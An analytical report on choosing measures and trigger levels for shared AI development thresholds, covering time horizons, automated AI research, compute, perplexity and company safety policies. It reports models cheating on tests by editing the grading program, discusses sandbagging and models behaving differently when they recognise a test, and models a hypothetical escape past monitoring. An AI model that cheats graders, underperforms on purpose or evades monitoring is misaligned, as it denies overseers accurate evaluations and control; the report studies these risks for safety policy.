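Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles range from 89 days, in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), to Anthropic's figure of roughly four months. They differ partly because they cover different periods. In the three results above, the horizon first grew from four minutes to an hour and a half, which is about 4.5 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. It then grew to 12 hours, which is three doublings, or one every four months. METR's estimate changes from 89 days to 131 if it starts from 2023 instead of 2024. Some estimates also use a stricter success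 rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, got 4.2 months in May 2026 for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Each estimate also rests on a small number of leading models, so one unusually good model near the end of the period can change the trend.

For a threshold agreement, this disagreement is tolerable. Time horizons would grow from 16 hours to 160 hours in about ten months at the faster rate and about thirteen at the slower one. Cheating is a much larger problem. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

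A model cheats when it gets a passing grade without doing the task, for example by changing the program that checks its answer. Counting such runs as failures gives the lowest horizon, counting them as successes gives the highest, and leaving them out gives one in between. Under a threshold of 160 hours, like the one Alder, Birch and Cedar chose, three companies would have to stop training if the highest figure were used, and none would if either of the others were. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or 13 to 18 months of progress at the rates above.

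Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much honest work a model can do, but less so for a threshold meant to prevent loss of control, because a model able to trick its grader has shown an ability that would be dangerous in a misaligned system. However, a model that edits the answer key on a 300-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 300 hours of work. It would probably be better to score cheating as failure and set a separate threshold for cheating. The developers would have to agree on the scoring rule before the test, since afterwards each would know which rule favored it.

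### How much AI research AI does

Automated AI R&D is arguably the most important capability for a threshold to cover, because it would speed up progress and let a misaligned system tamper with its own successor. It is hard to measure, because measuring the speedup requires estimating how fast research would have gone without the AI.

Code is the easiest thing to count. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, also argues that eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research speed. If writing code took no time, an engineer who used to spend half the day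 writing it and half deciding what to write could at most double the old kind of output. The rest of the increase would have to come from code that wasn't worth writing before.

Staff estimates aren't much better. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI. By October, the figure in informal polls on the company's internal chat was around 12. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. In a May review, METR (2026) had made a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its sample size and framing among other problems.

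Developers could use controlled tests to avoid guesswork. In one such test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. But because Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring in advance, the test doesn't measure how well a model chooses goals, which is the part of research that people still do clearly better.

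Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction, and asked a model what it would have done next. A second model, which could see how the session ended, then picked the better choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's choice to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly, the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall, and the increase is more informative than the level.

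#### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research Claude does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company carries out these tasks, and a separate Claude judge then rated each one from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

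Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so over 60% was at AL3, just below the level that counts as leading. If the Claude judge applied a slightly looser definition of "most of a task", much of that work could move up a level at once, with no change in what Claude can do. A rival using a different judge might get a very different number from the same work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges both the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to assess AI's work.

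The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure the speed of research. If those 26% took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A company might reach 90% and still wait weeks for its experiments to run. The index probably best measures how much work people are handing over, which is relevant to control even when research isn't getting faster.

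#### A twofold acceleration

Another approach is to measure results, regardless of who does the work. Such a trigger would apply when AI has made progress at least twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, and the speedup has lasted. Testing this requires knowing the old rate of progress, the new rate, and the share of the difference that AI caused.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure how much a developer's progress has sped up. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and measured progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Anthropic's models have climbed this index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is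 Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall judgement was that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 and AI's share of it is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a rate of 1.72. The overall rate would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to account for a doubling. By this crude calculation, an overall rate between 2 and 2.25 would count as "twice as fast" but not as "twice as fast because of AI". At a factor of 3, the top of METR's range, AI alone would account for a rate of 2.6, and both tests would be met.

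Analysts' choices also affect the result. The news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The choice of baseline would cause particular trouble between companies. A developer that began using AI heavily in 2024 would have a fast baseline and might never double it, even if its research were now moving faster than anyone's.

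Anthropic has a warning threshold for how much AI accelerates research, and readers of the same evidence disagree about whether the company has crossed it. The public version of its August risk report said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a post that she thought Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. The blogger thezvi reproduces her post in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

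Even if everyone agreed on the method, it would take months to establish a sustained acceleration, because doing so requires results from several new models. A trigger that requires certainty would delay the response until then. If the rate of progress had doubled, a six-month wait would allow as much progress as a year at the old rate.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is the simplest of these quantities to calculate, because it is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

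More compute generally makes a model more capable, but compute has no direct connection to misalignment. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a compute threshold could prevent a dangerous model from being built. Tests can only be run once the model exists. This is one reason treaty proposals often rely on compute limits.

There is no official current figure for the training compute of the leading models. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models. Outsiders have to estimate compute from chip purchases, electricity use and the models' performance. They can see a large data centre but can't tell whether its chips are training one model, running experiments or serving customers.

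Compute thresholds also miss improvements in method. If researchers learn to get the same capability from half the operations, a model that stays under a fixed limit can match one that would previously have exceeded it. METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an agreement that tracked only compute would not have detected the company roughly doubling its pace. This is a serious objection to using compute as the only trigger, though perhaps not to using it as a backstop, because a developer can't hide a doubling of its chips as easily as a better method.

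### Perplexity

OpenAI wants a measure that also captures clever ideas. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Eight days later, the company's leaders adopted it, alongside other evaluations, as their preferred basis for shared thresholds and the tiered limits they propose.

A language model begins as a predictor of text. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, it learns to guess the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of documents. Perplexity measures how well it guesses on text that it hasn't seen. If a text has *N* tokens, and the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came in position *i*, then

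perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, their product is 0.04, so their natural logarithms add up to −3.22. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives 0.80, which is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss. The perplexity is exp(0.80), or about 2.24. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between 2.24 equally likely options at each token, on average. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

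OpenAI published log-perplexities. In the table below, the third column converts them on the usual assumption of natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely options | Abilities OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful reasoning in written steps |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
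| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki favors perplexity as a measure because he thinks that new abilities emerge mainly from better prediction and that perplexity stays informative after benchmarks stop being useful. It also works whether people or AI systems did the research. He fears that AI could find many improvements to pretraining in quick succession as early as 2027, and wants developers to agree on a perplexity level that none will cross until they can monitor models better.

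Perplexity is only indirectly linked to loss of control. Pachocki expects methods for checking alignment to get worse as perplexity falls, but admits that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, which makes it hard to justify a threshold at any particular score. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also doubts how much the fall in perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once. A threshold can work without a causal link if the correlation holds after developers start using perplexity to guide their decisions, but that is a harder condition to meet.

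Pachocki himself lists four reservations, the first about comparing companies. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Another company's model may do worse only because it has seen less code in that style. Companies also split text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and another into 125, and both assign the whole passage the same probability, the first might score 0.80 and the second 0.64. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary size is enough to lower perplexity.

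A partial remedy is to test different companies' models on the same text. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission, and it scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because both companies split text into tokens in the same way. For developers that split it differently, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests measuring surprise per byte of text, which would give the two models in the example above the same score. The companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

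Pachocki's second reservation is that low perplexity isn't useful in itself. A score of 0.70 doesn't correspond to any job, whether dangerous or harmless. Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

His third objection is more damaging. Perplexity leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, including the training that teaches models to reason in steps before answering. As thezvi observes, OpenAI's own figures show that GPT-5.2 scored about the same on perplexity as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A perplexity threshold would have treated the two models as nearly identical, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A developer that had reached an agreed limit could therefore keep making its models more dangerous through later training.

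The last reservation is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest score a model could reach. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is unpredictable. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but a fifth if it is 0.30. Near the floor, small differences in score may correspond to large differences in ability, so evenly spaced limits on the score would allow larger and larger jumps in ability from one limit to the next.

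Perplexity therefore seems more useful as one of several measures than as the main one. It is good at detecting a sudden advance in pretraining, which Pachocki fears most, but poor at detecting nearly all advances made after pretraining.

### Why a model may score below its ability

A capability evaluation can only show what a model did under the conditions of the test. A model that fails may be unable to do the task, or the evaluators may not have drawn out its best performance. Doing so is called elicitation, and it depends on things like instructions, tools, time and the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts will probably fail if it gets only one attempt, but with ten independent attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer, it will solve the problem 89% of the time. Safety training can also lower a score, because a model that refuses to attack a simulated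 network may still be able to attack it.

Weak elicitation is especially likely when a model is new. Users often find better ways to work with a model months after its release, so better tools could push it past a threshold without further training. Developers would miss this if their agreement required testing each model only once.

The model may also recognise the test, which is more worrying. Test networks often look artificial, and a capable model may notice that the company has no customers or that all the files have the same date. It might then behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do worse on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of testing and training as perplexity falls. If so, low scores will become less reassuring as models approach the thresholds. High scores don't have this problem because, unless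 it cheats, a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, compare results across many settings, or briefly train the model on the dangerous task to see whether its score jumps, but none of these methods proves that an ability is absent. Perplexity on a fixed text may be harder for a model to fake, because evaluators read the model's predictions directly, without asking it to perform a task.

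### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Developers have long had reason to push benchmark scores up, for instance by training on problems similar to the benchmark's. A threshold reverses this incentive, because a developer near the threshold wants a low score.

A developer could get a poor score without making its model weaker. Under a limit on cyber tests, it could give evaluators a version that refuses to attack anything. Under a limit on Anthropic's index, staff could approve more of Claude's small decisions, so that the work counts as collaboration and not as leading. Under a compute limit, a developer could move effort from pretraining into whatever the definition leaves out. Under a perplexity limit, it could train on less code of the kind in the agreed text, keeping its score poor while the model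 improved elsewhere.

Engineers might redirect research towards abilities that the threshold doesn't cover. The measure would then no longer show how dangerous a system is, even if every reported score was correct.

Combining several measures makes it harder for a developer to avoid a threshold by gaming one of them. Holding back code data doesn't lower a model's score on a cyber test, and cutting pretraining doesn't hide a rise in research speed. But if crossing any one of five thresholds stops everybody's training, false alarms become more common. If all five must be crossed, one bad measure can block a needed stop. An agreement could also keep some tests secret and change them often, but this makes it harder for a developer to know in advance whether its next model will be allowed.

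### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can run cyber and time-horizon tests on any model a developer sells, so they can check published results. They can't test models kept for internal use, which are often the ones that matter. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because METR included unreleased models. thezvi notes that someone with only the public models could still have argued that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump.

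Anthropic's index, its staff polls and OpenAI's perplexity scores come from the companies themselves. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores because they depend on private code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. A testing institute could write its own secret text and run every developer's base model on it, but each developer would have to give the institute access to a model it normally keeps private.

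METR's work at Anthropic shows both such access and its limits. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing what drives the speedup could give others a roadmap for going faster. His concern is reasonable and applies to any good measure of automated research, because the evidence that would convince a rival that a threshold had been crossed may also help the rival cross it.

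| Quantity | Link to misalignment risk | Comparability across developers | Outside checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Direct for cyber operations, but only for the abilities tested | Good with the same tests, tools and number of attempts | Good for released models; unreleased ones need access |
| Time horizon | Fairly direct, through long unsupervised work | Good on the same tasks with the same rule for cheating; poor once models outgrow the tasks | Good for released models; unreleased ones need access |
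| Share of AI R&D that AI leads | Direct, through loss of human oversight of research | Poor, since each company would classify its own work | Very little without inside access |
| Acceleration caused by AI | Direct, through capabilities outrunning safety work | Poor, since baselines differ and AI's share is a guess | Overall pace partly visible; AI's share needs inside access |
| Training compute | Indirect, through general capability | Good for raw totals; poor as a guide to capability when methods differ | Chips and electricity partly visible; their use mostly not |
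| Perplexity | Indirect, and blind to training after pretraining | Good only with the same text and a common unit | None without the base model and the test text |

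## Where to set the threshold

After choosing a measure, developers must also choose the value at which they will act. With time horizons, for example, they might stop at 20, 160 or 2,000 hours. The choice depends partly on how much harm a model at each level could do and how much risk of that harm people will accept, so test results alone can't determine it.

### From an acceptable risk to a capability

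*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm directly. American aviation regulators, for example, want the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, which is only a stand-in for harm but is much easier to test.

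Aviation regulators can estimate risk from decades of flights, but nobody has a similar record of AI systems escaping human control. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk to accept, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those. A risk model connects the accepted risk to the capability thresholds by tracing the steps from a capability to a harm.

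Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar will accept a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a model escapes its developer's control. They guess that a model has a 5% chance of attempting to escape in a given year, and that monitoring has a 20% chance of missing the attempt. The chance of an unnoticed attempt is then 1%, so the risk stays within their limit only if the model succeeds in at most one in ten such attempts. Suppose also that an escape would take a skilled person 1,440 hours (nine months of work). On the simplest version of METR's curve, a model with a time horizon of 160 hours would succeed one time in ten, because 1/(1 + 1,440/160) = 0.1. With these invented numbers, the risk reaches the three companies' limit at their threshold of 160 hours.

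If monitoring missed only 10% of attempts, the model could succeed one time in five and the threshold would rise to 360 hours. If the chance of an attempt were 0.5% instead of 5%, even a model certain to succeed would stay within the limit, and there would be no threshold. A capability threshold therefore depends on a guess about misalignment, and people who disagree about that guess can't settle the number by testing models more carefully.

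Writing out the risk model at least makes the disagreement visible. Koessler and colleagues think that a risk threshold chosen in advance can prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but warn that it also gives companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates. Cedar, for example, could raise its threshold just by arguing that its monitoring is a little better than everyone thinks.

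Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts responded to 98 statements and generally agreed that several stakeholders should set thresholds. So far, AI companies have mostly set their own.

### The thresholds companies have set

Twelve companies had published safety policies when METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three of the policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three have thresholds for automated AI R&D.

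| Company and level | Threshold | Measure | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.2 | Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling | Rate of progress against an estimated rate without AI | In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell short |
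| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | A model causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for "several months" | Time per generation against 2024 | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates | Rate of progress against history, with no figure | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
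| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | Work done and its cost | Security level 4, and the same safety case |

The security levels concern how well a company protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft or tampering. A safety case is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind doesn't require one for further development, so its researchers could cross either threshold and then train a stronger model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its response to Critical capabilities when version 2 of the framework came out in 2025.

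Google DeepMind also has a lower level aimed directly at loss of control. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including from its own staff's use of the model, and add safeguards if the risk is too high. This level is more directly tied to the danger than any measure of research speed, but it will be hard to test for, because a model that can evade oversight may be able to hide that ability.

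Anthropic's wording, unlike the others', lets the company act on a forecast. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. FutureSearch reports that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's research levels as not reached. Because the definitions differ so much, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's research has sped up more than Google's or Anthropic's threshold is just easier to reach.

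Google DeepMind's policy also allows the company to accept less security than the table lists if its protection matches or exceeds that of similarly capable models elsewhere. This is nearly the reverse of a coordination point, because a rival's weak security becomes a reason to accept weak security. The company fairly argues that securing one model does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable one from another developer. But if every company reasoned this way, none would have to be the first to strengthen its security.

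### A common floor

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold for all companies and one procedure for measuring it, with each company free to be stricter. For cyber-attacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage from each success, then add up the results. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm, but acknowledge that this figure rests largely on their own rough guesses. They found too little evidence to set a minimum threshold for biological weapons.

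Anterola and colleagues don't base the threshold for automated research on expected harm because there is no earlier case from which to estimate it. Automated research could also cause harm in several ways, since it makes other dangers arrive sooner, leaves less time to build defences, and might make new models harder to understand. The researchers therefore use the observed rate of progress, which they can calculate from benchmark scores, and look for the least demanding rule that all three companies have in effect already accepted. They set the threshold at the point where a model causes AI progress to run at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

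Anthropic's twofold threshold and OpenAI's fivefold one can represent the same amount of extra progress. A year at double the usual speed produces 24 months of progress, a gain of 12 months. Three months at five times the usual speed produces 15 months of progress, which is also a gain of 12. The word "substantially" in Google DeepMind's threshold is vague enough to fit either.

To apply the rule, Anterola and colleagues compare a company's newest leading model with an earlier one:

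*r* = (new score − old score) / (time between the two models)

The company crosses the threshold if *r* is at least five times the baseline rate and the models are at least three months apart. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 about 134 days earlier, so *r* was 43.6 points a year. The baseline is 16.4 points a year, the rate at which Anthropic's scores rose between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic did not cross the threshold with Mythos Preview, because *r* was only 2.66 times the baseline. The baseline has to stay fixed, because if it rose along with progress, a steady acceleration might never cross the threshold.

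The rule doesn't separate AI's contribution to progress from that of extra chips or staff. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress deserves more precautions whatever causes it, since defences against every other AI risk have less time to catch up. This is a good reason to prefer their measure to one that depends on guessing AI's share.

The value of five is harder to defend. The two companies' rules are equivalent only for the durations in the calculation. A developer that ran at four times the old speed for a year would gain 36 months of extra progress, three times what either rule is supposed to catch, and would never cross the common floor. Anterola and colleagues intend the floor to be one that every company should be willing to accept, so it was likely to be permissive. It would probably trigger joint action too late.

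*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly objects that under OpenAI's original wording, about three years of progress could accumulate before the threshold took effect. That estimate depends heavily on how long "several" months is. At five times the speed, seven months would produce roughly three years of progress, while three months would produce 15 months of progress. The post proposes halting when METR's time horizon reaches two months of work.

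Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests a threshold in between, at three times the pace of software progress from 2020 to 2023. If a company normally halves the computing power it needs each year, tripling the pace means three halvings a year, so the same chips do the work of eight times as many. Forethought compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without more computing power, but starting from a model that is already extremely capable.

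### Leaving time to respond

A threshold at the danger level is too high, because capability keeps rising while people test the model, argue about the result and carry out the response. Google DeepMind allows for some of this with "alert thresholds", which it sets low enough to give warning if a model might reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. A simple formula gives an idea of how much lower a trigger should be:

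T = H × 2^(−L/D) / *k*

Here T is the measured time horizon at which the response should begin, H is the horizon that developers consider dangerous, L is the response lag, and D is how long horizons take to double. The error margin *k* allows for a model's true horizon being *k* times the measured one (it isn't the steepness of METR's curve).

If H = 160 hours, L = 4 months, D = 4 months and *k* = 3.4, horizons double once during the lag, so the true horizon must be no more than 80 hours when the response begins. Dividing by 3.4 gives a trigger of about 24 hours. With a doubling time of 89 days, the trigger falls to about 18 hours. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

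| Changed input | Trigger (hours) |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Doubling time of 89 days | 18 |
| Response lag of 1 month | 40 |
| Response lag of 12 months | 6 |
| Error margin of 1.7 | 47 |
| Error margin of 24 | 3 |

A four-month lag isn't pessimistic. METR thought that Anthropic's models of 15 July might already have crossed the company's research threshold, and Anthropic announced almost four months later that it had met the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports the company's admission that it didn't always notice accelerations promptly and might miss them again. The margin of 24 is about the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's highest and lowest results under different rules for handling cheating. Agreeing on a scoring rule would therefore raise the trigger more than responding faster would.

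Alder, Birch and Cedar set their trigger at the danger level, 160 hours, which left no room for delay or error. The two-month (320-hour) proposal has the same weakness. If the institute measured a horizon of 320 hours, the true horizon could be about 1,100 hours, and four months later it could be about 2,200, more than a year of one person's work.

On the illustrative numbers, the time to respond has probably already come. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026, and if horizons doubled every four months, the best models would have passed 24 hours that summer. METR's tasks were also too short to measure a 24-hour horizon reliably. Someone who thinks it is too early to stop could argue that models become dangerous well above 160 hours, that developers can respond within weeks, or that better tests would allow a smaller margin. All three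 are reasonable, but the last two depend on work that developers would have to do before signing.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A low trigger makes it less likely that developers miss a danger but more likely that they stop for nothing. Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that the model is dangerous. Let F be the cost of stopping needlessly and M the harm that stopping would avoid if the danger is real. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

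*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × F, or equivalently *p* > F / (F + M)

If a needless stop costs $50 billion and a justified one prevents $500 billion of harm on average, developers should stop once the probability of danger exceeds 9%. If that harm includes human extinction, the same calculation favours stopping at almost any probability, so people who disagree about whether extinction is possible will disagree about nearly every threshold.

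A company would apply the condition to its own costs and benefits. If it would bear only $50 billion of the harm but the whole cost of stopping, it would wait until the probability reached 50%. So even a company that weighs these honestly will set its threshold too high from everyone else's point of view. This supports Koessler and colleagues' preference for having regulators set thresholds.

False alarms also make later stops harder. Suppose one false alarm lowers the chance that developers obey the next, genuine alarm from 80% to 60%. That drop of 20 percentage points adds $100 billion in expected harm, so the total cost of the false alarm is $150 billion, and the probability needed to justify a stop rises from 9% to 23%. That probability is still far from certainty, but the increase is a serious argument against attaching an expensive response to a low threshold.

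Developers can reduce the conflict by attaching undemanding responses to low thresholds and demanding ones to high thresholds. At 24 hours they might test more often and prepare their monitoring, and at 80 hours they might stop training. Extra tests take little effort, so a false alarm at 24 hours does little damage. Stopping at 80 hours would also take less time, because some of the preparation would already be done.

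Even without a lower threshold, more testing can reduce the chance of missing a dangerous capability. Anterola and colleagues set their lowest floor for cyber capability at any success in completing a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model had completed it before 2026, but GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. To avoid relying on one noisy result, they want the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success in any number of attempts meets that condition. This seems acceptable, since a model that has completed the attack once without cheating has shown that it can. The larger problem is that a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

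### Bargaining over the terms

According to *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, people adjust the terms of a conditional policy to suit themselves, for instance by lobbying for exceptions. The thresholds for automated research have many such terms: the baseline years, the index, the models to compare, how long an acceleration must last and how much of it AI must have caused.

These choices can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Anterola and colleagues got 2.66 for Claude Mythos Preview by comparing it with Opus 4.5. Comparing it with Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview, gives 3.29. If the threshold were three, Mythos Preview would have crossed it only in the comparison with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's lawyers could easily have argued for using the lower figure.

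The reply is that shared definitions remove this freedom. Anterola and colleagues' three-month minimum gap, for example, determines which earlier model to use. Companies still bargain over the definitions, but they do so before signing, when they know less about which definition will favour them. A company also can't change a shared definition alone, as it can its own policy. Anthropic once listed cyber-attacks as a category for which it would work out a threshold later, then dropped the category in version 3.0 of its policy without setting one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. Either company may have had good reasons, but neither needed its rivals' agreement.

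Some thresholds also need less bargaining than others. Anterola and colleagues chose the first complete network attack partly because the line between none and one is harder to dispute than a success rate of, say, 5%. That line could serve as a focal point for agreement. But models succeed more often when they can process more text during the attempt, and researchers have found no point at which this stops helping. The rule therefore also needs a limit on how much text a model can process, which Anterola and colleagues set at 100 million tokens. A company could reasonably ask why the limit isn't 50 million or 500 million.

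Shared definitions answer the objection well when the terms can be counted, as dates, scores and tokens can. They work less well for AI's share of an acceleration, which remains a guess however carefully the companies define it. The definitions also need updating, because as models reach top scores on the benchmarks in the index, someone has to add harder ones, and the choice may change the measured rate. The companies have to bargain again over each revision, this time knowing how close they are to the threshold.

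### When GPT-6 Astra crossed a threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Being unable to rule out a capability is a cautious standard for a threshold, because it requires a response before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the preliminary evidence about Astra as one reason for strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards.

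On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, with suitable tools and access, the model can, without step-by-step human guidance, find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

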